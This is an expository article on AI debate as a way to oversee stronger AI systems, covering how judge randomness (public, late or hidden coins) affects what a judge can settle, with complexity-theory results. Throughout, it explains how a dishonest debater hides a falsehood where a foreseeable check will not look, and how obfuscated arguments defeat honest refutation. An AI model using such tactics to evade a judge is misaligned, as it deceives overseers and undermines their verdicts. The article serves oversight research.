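# Hidden Judge Randomness in AI Debate

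## How a debate is judged and where chance can enter

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. Training a system on human ratings requires people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and for some tasks nobody can, because the answer is too long or its flaw too subtle. A second system with the same abilities could point out the flaw, so the person would only have to judge the dispute.

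The judge in the original game makes no random choices. Researchers have since added random choices in several places, and it matters a good deal whether the debaters can foresee them.

### The game

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer (the two answers may agree).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
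4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Where it holds, honesty is the best strategy, because the opponent can win by refuting a lie.

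In the running example, two debaters recommend a holiday destination to the judge. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so at first the judge would side with Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither tries to list every consideration about beaches and temperatures. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has in effect conceded that Bali beat Alaska.

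### One path for the whole tree

The full reasoning behind an answer is a tree. Each claim rests on sub-claims, each sub-claim can be challenged, and so on down to statements simple enough to check. Nobody can read the whole tree, and a debate follows only one path through it. The path is informative because an opponent trying to win helps choose it. A capable opponent will steer the debate toward a false claim if there is one. If the debate still ends at a true statement, that is evidence that the branches the opponent passed over are sound too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur who could never evaluate the moves can still count the final score and learn which of two masters is probably stronger.

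Counting the prime numbers below $2^n$ makes the idea exact. Testing a single number is quick, but there are $2^n$ of them, and the best cited method for counting the primes takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. In the debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and Bob names one that is false. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. Continuing with one chosen sub-claim and dropping the rest is called recursion. It goes on until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

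Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She puts four of them in 0–7 and three in 8–15. The first count is right, so Bob names the upper half. Alice then claims one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, and Bob names 12–15. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob names 14–15. Alice now has to say which number is prime. She says 15, and the judge divides it by 3. Alice could choose where to put the extra prime, but she couldn't avoid placing it. The judge has checked four small sums and one number. For a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, the judge would check a hundred sums and one number.

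Bob knew which half to pick at every split, and the argument depends on this. If he had to guess, he would reach the number 15 one time in sixteen, and he would find a single error among $2^n$ numbers one time in $2^n$. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in practice when they tried the game with human debaters and judges in *Debate update*. Dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a few flaws neither debater can locate.

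Newer protocols still build on the recursive game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the game with code review. One debater writes a change to a program, the other looks for flaws in it, and the human judge settles only a narrow point, such as which version of a library runs in production.

### What a judge can settle with help

To measure how far such help reaches, theorists replace the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Complexity theorists call this judge a verifier or a referee. Five classes of problem serve as the measuring rod:

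- P holds the problems that such a judge can solve alone.
- NP holds the problems for which a single helper can supply a short proof of every "yes" answer, which the judge then checks.
- PSPACE holds the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a judge can settle them by listening to two debaters.
- EXP holds the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and as far as anyone knows a judge needs more than the plain debate game to settle all of them.
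- NEXP holds the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length; according to Barnes and Christiano, debate reaches this far with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent that does not know how the debate went on.

Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP and that NP is smaller than NEXP, but no one has proved that any two neighbouring classes in the list differ.

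Perfect play in a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Write $H(q)$ for the judge's verdict on a question $q$ without help. With one helper, the verdict becomes $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning that there is a statement $x$ that makes the judge say yes. With an opponent, it becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning that Alice has a statement $x$ that makes the judge say yes whatever the reply $y$. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a textbook theorem, any problem in PSPACE can be written as such a chain with polynomially many links. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since it assumes debaters of unlimited power and a judge who never errs. The argument also uses no randomness.

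A debate protocol works if it is complete, meaning that an honest debater with the right answer wins, and sound, meaning that a dishonest debater with a wrong answer loses. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties for a debate without chance: whichever answer is right, the debater defending it can force the correct verdict, whatever the opponent does. When the judge tosses coins, the two properties become probabilities. For example, a protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. If the debater on the right side plays honestly, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate with fresh coins and taking the majority verdict can make the chance of a wrong verdict as small as one likes.

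### Where a coin can come in

A coin, in what follows, is any random choice made by or for the judge. It can decide at least four things.

A random draw can pick the sub-claim that the debaters take up next. In Barnes and Christiano's structured format, both debaters state claims, raise objections and may each propose where to continue, and the draw can choose between their proposals. With an unrestricted draw, a dishonest debater could ask for the same question again whenever it won the draw, and the debate might never reach anything the judge understood. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a little of their score for the right to choose, and used the draw only in rounds where both were willing to do so.

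Chance can also enter through a spot-check, in which the judge directly inspects a randomly chosen part of a finished argument. In the basic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge looks only at that step. They also define a randomised judge, who randomly chooses which parts of a completed transcript to read and must reach the right verdict with probability at least 2/3.

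In cross-examination, a coin flip can determine which question is asked. The saved copy of the debater has no record of which branch the debate took, so it can still lack the result of a draw that the live debater has already seen.

Finally, the judge can be chosen at random. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy. They also expect a trained model of human judgement to decide most debates, because human time is expensive. A random draw could then select which debates a person judges again.

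The result of a debate can depend on who supplies the randomness. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate about a simulation with random noise at every step. If the debater Alice can choose the noise herself, she can make each step look plausible while reaching a final result that would almost never occur. Fixing the random numbers as part of the question prevents this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a practical system could learn to play the resulting game.

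### Public, late and hidden coins

Suppose Alice has to support a false conclusion with ten sub-claims. Nine can be true, but one has to be false, and she decides which. The judge has time to check one, chosen by rolling a ten-sided die.

If the judge rolls a seven in front of Alice before she writes, she makes statement seven true and puts the falsehood in statement three, and the judge, who checks only statement seven, never catches it. A public coin is one whose result the debaters see as soon as it lands.

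If the judge rolls the die only after all ten sub-claims are written down, it has a one in ten chance of landing on the false one. This is a late coin, meaning a random choice the judge makes only after the debaters have committed to everything it may test. A commitment is a statement that a debater can no longer change once later choices are known. The judge can make this roll in public because Alice can no longer use the result.

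The judge could also roll at the start and keep the number secret while Alice writes. This is a hidden coin (complexity theorists say "private coin"), meaning one the judge has tossed and is using while at least one debater still has to answer without knowing the result. The judge again catches the falsehood one time in ten. Keeping the number secret is no better than waiting to roll here, because in both cases Alice places the falsehood without knowing the number. Waiting is also safer, because a secret number can leak.

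Making a debater commit to an answer in advance can help the honest side even when no coin is tossed. Irving and colleagues tested this in a toy debate about images of handwritten digits. Two debaters took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could switch between false digits. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

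### When a late coin is not enough

A roll at the end of the debate works only if the judge can go back and check what was said. Suppose Alice's ten sub-claims are instead ten stories, which she tells in parallel, one sentence of each at a time. The judge has no transcript, only a notebook with room for one story, and has to follow story seven from its first sentence to notice that it contradicts itself. A roll at the end comes too late because the notebook probably holds the wrong story. If the roll is at the start but public, Alice knows which story to keep consistent. The judge has a one-in-ten chance of catching the contradiction only if the roll is at the start and stays secret.

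*Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) studies a judge of this kind, who reads the debate strictly in order and has a small, fixed memory. In one construction, the debaters describe, step by step, the run of a machine that reads its input through $k$ pointers at once. The judge can track only one pointer, picks it secretly with $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ coin tosses, and compares every report about it with the input. A debater who defends a false result has to misreport at least one pointer, and one who knew the judge's pick would misreport a different pointer. Because the pick is secret, a judge choosing among eight pointers has at least a one in eight chance of tracking a misreported one. The debaters repeat the run, with a new secret pick each time, and after twenty runs the chance that the judge accepts the false result is at most $(7/8)^{20}$,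 about 7%.

Debates between AI systems leave a written record that the judge can search, so short memory is a weak reason for keeping the judge's random choices secret. A better reason is that the judge interacts with the debaters. If the judge randomly picks sub-claim seven and starts asking about it, the debater gives every later answer knowing which sub-claim the judge is checking. To use a random choice while the debaters are still answering, the judge has to either behave in a way that does not reveal it or question someone who has not seen the earlier exchanges.

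There are therefore two things to measure: what unpredictability adds compared with a check the debaters can foresee, and what secrecy adds once the judge can wait for the debaters to commit themselves. With the ten written sub-claims, unpredictability raised the chance of catching Alice from zero to one in ten, and secrecy added nothing further. With the ten stories, the whole gain depended on secrecy.

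## Theorems on coins that stay hidden during the debate

The oldest theorems on hidden coins concern a judge who faces only one debater, whom complexity theorists call a prover. The prover has unlimited computing power and wants the judge to accept a claim, whether or not it is true. The judge runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. Theorists know exactly what hiding the coins adds to this game, so it is a useful starting point for the game with two debaters.

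### Telling two scrambled graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the relabelling, which the judge checks. Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because there are $n!$ ways to relabel $n$ points and nobody knows a type of short proof that rules them all out for every non-isomorphic pair.

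With a hidden coin, the judge can test the claim anyway:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The judge relabels the points of that graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph the judge picked.
4. If the answer is wrong, the judge rejects the claim that the graphs differ.

Suppose one graph is a path, with four points in a row, and the other is a star, with one central point and a line from it to each of three others. However the judge relabels them, only the star has a point with three lines, so the prover answers correctly every time. Now suppose both graphs are paths and differ only in their labels. There are 12 ways to label a path of four points, and the scrambled copy is equally likely to be any of them, whichever graph the judge started from. The copy therefore contains no information about the coin, and the prover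 is right half the time, no matter how much computing power it has. After $k$ rounds with fresh coins, a false claim survives with probability $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a million for $k = 20$.

If the prover can see the coin, the test is worthless, because the result of the toss is the answer. The judge also can't delay the toss, because it needs the result to write the question. The judge therefore seems to need secrecy in this case.

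### Doing the same with public coins

Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that a judge with one prover can settle with public coins anything it could settle with hidden coins, using at most two extra rounds. Sudan and Glasser's MIT lecture notes, *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory* (2007), give a version in which the public-coin judge errs in one direction only, always accepting a true claim from an honest prover.

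The proof replaces the question with one about the size of a set. For the graphs, the set contains every pair made up of a labelled version of either graph and a relabelling that leaves that version unchanged. A path of four points has 12 labelled versions, and two relabellings leave each unchanged (doing nothing and reversing the order), which makes 24 pairs. A star has four labelled versions and six such relabellings for each, which also makes 24. The set therefore has 48 pairs if the graphs differ and 24 if they are isomorphic. The judge publicly draws a random rule that sorts all conceivable pairs into 128 boxes, and names one box. The prover must produce a pair from the set that lands in that box, along with a relabelling that proves the pair belongs to the set. The prover can do this at most 19% of the time with 24 pairs, and at least 30% of the time with 48. Repeating the test enough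 times distinguishes the two cases. The prover knows the result of every toss but can't exploit it, because the two graphs fix the size of the set. In the general proof, the set consists of the coin sequences on which the original judge would have accepted, and the prover shows message by message that it is large.

This conversion makes the honest prover do more work. In the hidden-coin test, the prover only has to recognise a graph, while in the public test it has to search up to $2 \cdot n!$ pairs for one that lands in the right box. Arnon and Rothblum point out in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor, and they study which hidden-coin proofs can become public without that increase. A prover with limited computing power may therefore win an honest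 case under hidden coins but fail to win it under public ones, even though the two games are equally powerful in theory.

With one prover, public coins expand the set of problems the judge can settle from NP, the class it can settle without coins, to PSPACE. The whole gain comes from the prover's inability to predict the coins, since the judge tosses new ones after each message, when the prover can no longer change what it has said. Keeping the coins secret does not let the judge settle any more problems.

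### Two debaters who hear everything

A judge with two opposing debaters can decide every problem in PSPACE without tossing a coin, and public coins do not let it decide any others. The debate can be represented as a tree with a branch for every possible sequence of statements and coin tosses. An algorithm can compute Alice's chance of winning under perfect play by walking through this tree, taking the highest chance where Alice speaks, the lowest where Bob speaks, and the average where the judge tosses a coin. The tree has exponentially many branches, but each has polynomial length, and the algorithm needs to remember only the branch it is on. It therefore uses polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

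Suppose the judge now hides the coins but both debaters still see every message, including the judge's questions. The debaters then have the same information as each other, and the algorithm can still walk through the tree by averaging over all the coin sequences that fit the messages so far. So a judge who runs in polynomial time and speaks to both debaters at once can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, whether or not the coins are hidden.

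*The Complexity of Debate Checking* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2014) proves a related result for a silent judge, who reads the debate but asks no questions. If the judge's only limit is polynomial time, debates can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, however many hidden coins the judge tosses. Such a judge could write down the whole debate and toss the coins at the end, so hiding the coins gives the judge no more power than tossing them after the debate.

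Their proof also covers debates in which Bob can pass the judge notes that Alice does not see. The debaters first hold the public part, with Bob leaving a blank wherever he would have passed a note. Then Alice stops talking and Bob reads out all his notes. Alice could not have reacted to the notes, so she loses nothing when Bob delivers them late. With a silent polynomial-time judge, the class of problems that debate can decide is therefore still PSPACE, even with both hidden coins and these notes.

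### Questioning the debaters separately

The judge gains more by talking to each debater in private. Complexity theorists call this a refereed game, and the main theorem about it rests on these assumptions:

- The judge runs in polynomial time, tosses hidden coins and exchanges polynomially many rounds of messages with the debaters.
- Neither debater sees what passes between the judge and the other debater, unless the judge passes it on.
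- Both debaters have unlimited computing power, remember everything they have seen and may toss coins of their own.
- The debater on the right side can win with high probability, say 3/4, whatever the opponent does.

Under these assumptions the judge can settle every problem in EXP, as Feige and Kilian proved in *Making games short* (1997). Demirci and colleagues use this result as their comparison for the silent judge. An earlier algorithm by Koller and Megiddo (1992) shows that such a judge can settle no problem outside EXP.

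When questions are private, a debater can't tell apart some situations on different branches of the tree, and it has to behave the same way in all of them. An algorithm therefore has to find a complete strategy, with an entry for each of exponentially many situations, rather than work out the best move on one branch and then discard that branch. Koller and Megiddo's algorithm finds such a strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The tree is exponentially large, so the upper bound is exponential time.

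The same restriction helps the judge. In a plain debate, Alice can defend the result of a simulation with exponentially many steps by recursion, stating the situation at each halfway point. As Irving and colleagues note, this works only if a description of the situation is short enough to state. Suppose that it is instead a table with $2^{100}$ entries. Nobody can read out the table, but the judge can ask Alice for a single entry. If she knows what Bob has said and which of his claims the judge wants to compare with hers, she can invent an entry that fits. If she doesn't know, her answer has to stand up to every comparison the judge might be making, and describing one real table becomes the safest course. This is only the intuition. Alice remembers her earlier answers and can build later lies around them, and a proof has to deal with that. (Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination removes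 this memory, which is how it reaches NEXP.)

Demirci and colleagues describe a debate in which Bob's messages are hidden from Alice, but he can hear everything she says. Alice writes out the run of a machine as a series of snapshots, and Bob marks for the judge the two snapshots between which she makes an error. If she could see his first mark, she would write the next snapshot correctly, and Bob would look like the liar. With this one-way secrecy, a judge who can speak to the debaters needs only a small, fixed memory to settle any problem that an algorithm can settle, if time is unlimited.

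The gain from PSPACE to EXP therefore comes from one debater knowing something the other does not. A hidden coin helps the judge use this difference in knowledge, but does not create it when both debaters hear every question and answer. There is a gain only if EXP is larger than PSPACE.

### A judge with little memory

Secrecy can help even a silent judge, with debaters who hear each other, if the judge has too little memory to keep the debate. Consider a judge whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question. It can hold a fixed number of counters and positions. For a question of a million symbols, one position takes about 20 bits. The judge reads the debate once, from beginning to end, and both debaters see everything the other writes. What the judge can settle then depends on the coins:

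| Coins | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| None | P |
| A fixed number, hidden | P |
| Public | At most NP |
| Logarithmically many, hidden | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many, hidden | PSPACE |

Demirci and Say report that Anne Condon proved the limit for public coins in 1989. They proved the result for polynomially many hidden coins in 2012 and left open what a judge could do with fewer. In the 2014 paper, they and Yakaryılmaz showed that logarithmically many are enough.

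In the 2012 protocol, the debaters argue about the run of a machine that takes $t$ steps. They take turns choosing its moves, and after each step Bob writes down a snapshot of the machine, $t$ symbols long. The judge can't remember a whole snapshot, so before the run begins it secretly picks a position and compares only the three symbols there in each snapshot with the three in the same place in the next. Three symbols are enough because one step of the machine changes only the area around its current position. If Bob is defending a false result, he has to falsify at least one step, and the judge catches him with probability at least $1/t$. The debaters then repeat the run, and the judge picks a new position.

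For a machine with 1,000 steps, the judge misses the error in any one run with probability at most 999/1,000. After 5,000 runs, the chance of missing it every time is below 1%. The debaters would have to write about five billion symbols, so the theorem shows what is possible, not a practical design. But the number of symbols grows only polynomially, and the judge's notes fit into a few counters. If Bob knew which position the judge was checking, he would put the error elsewhere in every run and never lose.

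The 2014 protocol needs fewer coins. Alice and Bob take turns choosing true or false for the variables of a long formula, and the judge has to find out whether the finished formula is true. The judge cannot remember all the choices, so the debaters state them twice, first in the order they make them and then in the order the formula uses them. During the second reading, the judge can check the formula piece by piece. The judge must also check that neither debater changed any choices between the readings.

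To do this, the judge secretly picks a prime number $p$ and another number $r$. The judge codes each choice as a number $x_i$ and computes a fingerprint of each list as it goes by:

$$\prod_i (x_i + r) \bmod p$$

The product doesn't depend on the order of the entries, so the same choices always give the same fingerprint. Take $p = 101$ and $r = 4$. A list with the entries 3 and 5 gives $7 \times 9 = 63$. If the debater changes the 5 to a 6, the result is 70, and the judge notices. A debater who knew $p$ and $r$ could search for a false list with the right fingerprint. For example, 0 and 37 give $4 \times 41 = 164$, which also leaves 63 after division by 101. In the real protocol, the judge draws $p$ from a range of much larger primes, and the chance that two different lists share a fingerprint shrinks at least in proportion to the length of the formula. The judge needs to compare only the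 two lists of the debater who is about to win.

In 2012, Demirci and Say called their result strong evidence that private coins make debate judges more powerful. The 2014 paper limits this claim to judges with logarithmic memory, and adds that a judge whose only limit is polynomial time is just as powerful when it reveals its coins. The narrower claim is more reliable, but the result is still evidence rather than proof, because PSPACE might equal NP.

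Short memory has a similar effect when there is only one prover. According to *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins*, even a fixed number of hidden coins lets a judge with a small, fixed memory verify considerably more. Goldwasser and Sipser proved their conversion for judges with polynomial time and memory, and it does not automatically extend to judges who must forget most of what they read.

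One reason to take these theorems seriously is that people also forget most of what they read. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose human judge can follow only three at a time. They point out that debate with such a judge still reaches PSPACE without coins if each statement can be long enough to contain everything needed for the next one. A judge with logarithmic memory can't hold even one such statement. A person comparing two 40-page statements is probably closer to this judge than to one who absorbs every page.

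But a person with a written transcript can turn back to any page, so a coin flipped late works as well as a hidden one flipped earlier. The small-memory theorems support hidden coins mainly where the judge can't go back, such as in a spoken hearing or with a stream of output so large that nobody stores it.

### What carries over to AI debaters

All of these results assume that the honest debater can find a winning strategy if there is one. Finding it can take exponential time in a refereed game. In the debate with snapshots, Bob has to mark an error before Alice has made it. The theorem allows this because it only requires that some winning series of marks exists against each of Alice's strategies, but a real debater would have to predict her errors. AI debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments are cases in which the honest debater cannot find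 the flaw. In such cases, a theorem about perfect play does not show that the judge will reach the right verdict.

The equivalence between public and hidden coins, however, holds for debaters with unlimited computing power. Arnon and Rothblum's point about running time suggests that a hidden coin could still save the honest side work, even where it doesn't let debate solve more problems. This seems to me the better theoretical reason to study hidden coins for AI debate, though their work concerns one prover and the saving may not carry over to two.

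The EXP result also requires that the debaters not hear each other. In the original game, both debaters read everything, and much of the value of debate comes from this, because Bob can refute only what he has heard. Demirci and colleagues note that a judge who questions the debaters separately can pass on selected statements. The judge then has to decide which statements to pass on.

Hidden information can also make randomness part of good play. Suppose Alice has to put a falsehood in one of two sealed documents, and Bob, who has seen neither, may name one for the judge to open. If Bob always names the first, Alice will learn to put the falsehood in the second, and he will never win. His best strategy is to toss a coin, which wins half the time. The honest debater therefore has to be unpredictable as well as truthful. The judge can supply random bits on request, but the debater still has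 to learn how to use them. When both debaters see everything and take turns, neither needs to randomise, because there is always a fixed best move.

Irving and colleagues prefer perfect information for much the same reason. They consider letting the debaters speak simultaneously, which would remove any advantage from going first, but warn that this might make the game noisier or harder to learn. They also observe that two players with limited computing power lack perfect information even in chess or Go, because neither can see what the other is thinking, and they call this unfortunate if the goal is perfect play.

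As a remedy, Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater read the other's activations from earlier turns, meaning the internal numbers a neural network computes to produce its output. The two debaters would then effectively be one system playing against itself. They expect this to make nearly perfect play easier to learn and deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. During training, each debater would treat the other's activations as fixed, so that Alice could not learn to adjust her activations to manipulate Bob.

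If the debaters share activations, the judge can't question Alice privately, because Bob can read traces of the questions in her activations. The judge could still use coins that it shows to neither debater. But the debaters would then know the same things, and a polynomial-time judge with hidden coins can then decide only the problems in PSPACE, which plain debate can already decide.

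## Theorems on random checks of a finished debate

A judge who flips coins only after the debate ends has no secret to keep during it, but still has to read the record, so theorists compare such judges by how many bits they must read. Two theorems count different bits, so although both are correct, the one from 1995 suggests that coins save nearly all of this reading and the one from 2026 suggests that they save very little.

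### How little a judge can read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge who uses no randomness must read to always reach the right verdict, provided the debater on the right side plays perfectly. The judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. Bits read from the input (the data that the question is about) and from the debate both count, but the length of the debate does not matter.

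Suppose the input is the row 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 and the question is whether it has an odd number of ones. It has five, but Alice claims that the number is even. She must write a running tally after each bit from the second onward, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. The true tally is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Alice needs it to end in 0, so she writes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Bob points to the sixth entry. The judge reads the entry before it (0), the input bit that Alice was adding (1) and the sixth entry (0), and sees that the tally should have changed. Bob's pointer takes three bits because he has eight options, which are to challenge one of the seven entries or accept them all, so the judge reads six bits in total.

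Each entry in the tally is the output of a gate, a step that combines two bits into one. Any calculation on inputs of a given length breaks down into such gates, and a network of them is a circuit. Alice writes the value of every gate, Bob points to one, and the judge reads the pointer, the value of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of size $s$ this comes to

$$\log s + 3$$

bits, with logarithms to base 2. For a row of a million bits, the judge reads 23. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination, although nobody questions a saved copy of a debater.)

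With recursion, the judge needs one bit for each layer of the circuit, plus one. That is only a few bits for a shallow circuit, but for a circuit with a million layers of a million gates each, recursion needs about a million bits, while pointing needs 43.

A judge without coins cannot do much better than pointing. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, which can lead to different next reads, so a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ positions over all possible debates. If the answer depends on every one of $n$ input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least $\log n$ bits, or 20 for a million-bit row. Proving that any problem needs much more than this is hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a lower bound of $\log n + 6$ for a specific problem in NP would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates,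 while the best known lower bound for such problems is about $5n$.

### Which problems need only a logarithmic number of bits

The main theorem in the same paper is that a judge can settle a problem by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, or at most some fixed multiple of $\log n$, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial space if it also gets a text of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length.

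To show that a logarithmic number of bits is enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from an ordinary debate whose judge runs in polynomial time. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The real judge checks only that gate. If the calculation has polynomially many gates, Bob can identify one with a logarithmic number of bits.

In the other direction, a judge who reads at most $a \log n$ bits can reach only about $n^a$ places in the debate. The debaters can skip any round the judge could never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The crib sheet is a polynomial-size table that lists which bit the judge reads next after each sequence of answers.

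Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is about right for counting ones, but $O(\log n)$ omits a constant factor that depends on the problem. If the judge's calculation takes $n^3$ gates, the same method requires reading 63 bits, which is still very few.

### Replacing a random judge with a fixed one

Letting the judge flip coins might reduce the number further. The random judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work can read randomly chosen bits of both the input and the finished transcript. It must have a 2/3 chance of reaching the right verdict whenever the debater on the right side has played honestly.

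Such a judge still has to read at least $\log n - 3$ bits if the answer depends on every input bit. Take two rows of a million bits that differ only in bit 412,007, so that one has an even number of ones and the other an odd number. Let Alice argue as she honestly would about the even row, and Bob as he honestly would about the odd one. The transcript fits both rows, and one debater is honest in each case, so the judge can distinguish the rows only by reading bit 412,007. The same construction works for every other position. Across all debates, a fixed judge who reads fewer than $\log n - 3$ bits each time can reach fewer than an eighth of the positions. For the other seven eighths, this judge gives the same verdict on both rows and is wrong about one of them, so its error rate is at least 7/16. A random judge amounts to a fixed judge picked at random, so its average error rate is also at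 least 7/16, which is more than the permitted 1/3. For a million bits, the judge must therefore read at least 17 bits with coins and 20 without.

The paper's other theorem on random judges puts a limit on what coins can save for any question. If a random judge can decide a debate by reading $q$ bits, a fixed judge can decide the question by reading fewer than

$$q + \log(2k + n) + 10$$

bits, where $n$ is the length of the input and $k$ is the number of bits each debater writes. With $q = 20$ and $k = n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the terms are 20, about 21.5 and 10, so the fixed judge reads about 52 bits at most.

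The proof uses a theorem from *Private vs. common random bits in communication complexity* (Newman, 1991) about two parties who jointly compute an answer. "Private" there means that each party tosses its own coins, and nobody is trying to exploit them. The argument carries over to a random judge. Tossing all the judge's coins in advance gives one fixed judge, and a long list of judges drawn this way can decide by majority vote. For any one input and transcript, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks exponentially with the length of the list. With $12(2k+n)$ judges, that chance is so small that some list must have a correct majority on all $2^{2k+n}$ combinations of input and transcript.

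In the example, this list has 36 million judges. Each amounts to a circuit of about three million gates, and the total is about 113 trillion gates, including those that count the votes. Alice writes the value of every gate, and Bob points to a wrong one. His pointer takes 47 bits, so the judge reads 50 bits in total, slightly fewer than the general formula allows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that randomisation does not help in the interesting regime, meaning problems in PSPACE/poly. This is correct in terms of growth, since both judges read a logarithmic number of bits. But the fixed judge in the example may read two and a half times as many bits as the randomised one, and the debate grows from two million bits to 113 trillion. Debaters with unlimited computing power could still write that much, but randomisation would save real debaters a great deal of work.

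### A constant number of bits

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a random judge needs even less of the transcript. Their polynomial-time judge waits for the debate to end, tosses $O(\log n)$ coins and reads a constant number of debate bits, however long the question is. This is enough to decide every problem in PSPACE. The judge always accepts a true claim if its defender plays correctly, and it accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2 in each check.

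The proof begins with a judge who reads a few whole messages. Alice and Bob again take turns setting the variables of a formula, which Alice wants to make true. Each message is a tree that repeats the player's replies to every line of play so far, so an honest player's later trees contain all the earlier ones. If each message contained only the latest choice, the judge would have to read them all.

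The judge reads the last tree from each player. If both trees follow the rules, they share exactly one line of play. If that line is complete, the judge checks whether its choices make the formula true. If it is incomplete, a player has stalled, and the judge picks one of Alice's earlier messages at random, along with Bob's message just before it. Alice loses if her earlier tree is not part of her last one or if she left Bob's latest move unanswered. Bob loses if his earlier tree is not part of his last one.

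A stalling Alice can pass this check only in rounds where she moved the shared line further than ever before. With $n$ variables, there are at most $n-1$ such rounds. If there are 100 variables and the judge draws from 10,000 rounds, she passes with probability below 1%, and the judge reads four messages.

These messages can be long, and a lie might change only one bit. So that the judge doesn't have to read whole messages, Condon and colleagues make the players encode them in a way that spreads a small difference over the whole text. One step of the encoding replaces a string with the parities of all possible selections of its bits. The strings 101 and 100 differ in one place out of three, but their encodings, 01011010 and 00001111, differ in four places out of eight. Any two different strings differ in exactly half of their encoded bits, so reading one encoded bit at random distinguishes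 them half the time. The length of this code grows exponentially with the length of the string, so Condon and colleagues first turn each message into a list of values of a polynomial, which are short numbers, and then apply the parity code to each number.

Alice's final message adds a proof for each possible outcome of the judge's coins. Each proof shows that the judge would have accepted after reading the full messages, or that Bob encoded one of his messages badly. The proofs are written so that the judge can check them by reading a constant number of bits.

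Repeating the history in every message makes the debate very long. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, avoids this with codes for conversations over a noisy line, which still work if an adversary corrupts nearly an eighth of the bits. Bob can then ensure that a debate over a false claim differs in a constant fraction of its bits from every debate the judge would accept. If the original judge's calculation takes $s$ gates, Drucker's debate has about $s$ bits, up to logarithmic factors.

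### Why the two results agree

In the 1995 theorem, a random judge reads only a constant number of bits, while the 2026 theorem requires at least $\log n - 3$ for many of the same problems. But Condon and colleagues count only debate bits, and their judge reads the entire input without those bits counting. To find out whether a million-bit row has an odd number of ones, this judge counts them and reads nothing of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count input bits too, and their lower bound comes entirely from the input bit that the judge did not read.

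| Coins | Bits that count | Bits read | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Debate only | Constant | P |
| Logarithmically many, tossed at the end | Debate only | Constant | PSPACE |
| None | Input and debate | $O(\log n)$ | PSPACE/poly |
| Any number, tossed at the end | Input and debate | At least $\log n - 3$ if every input bit matters | |

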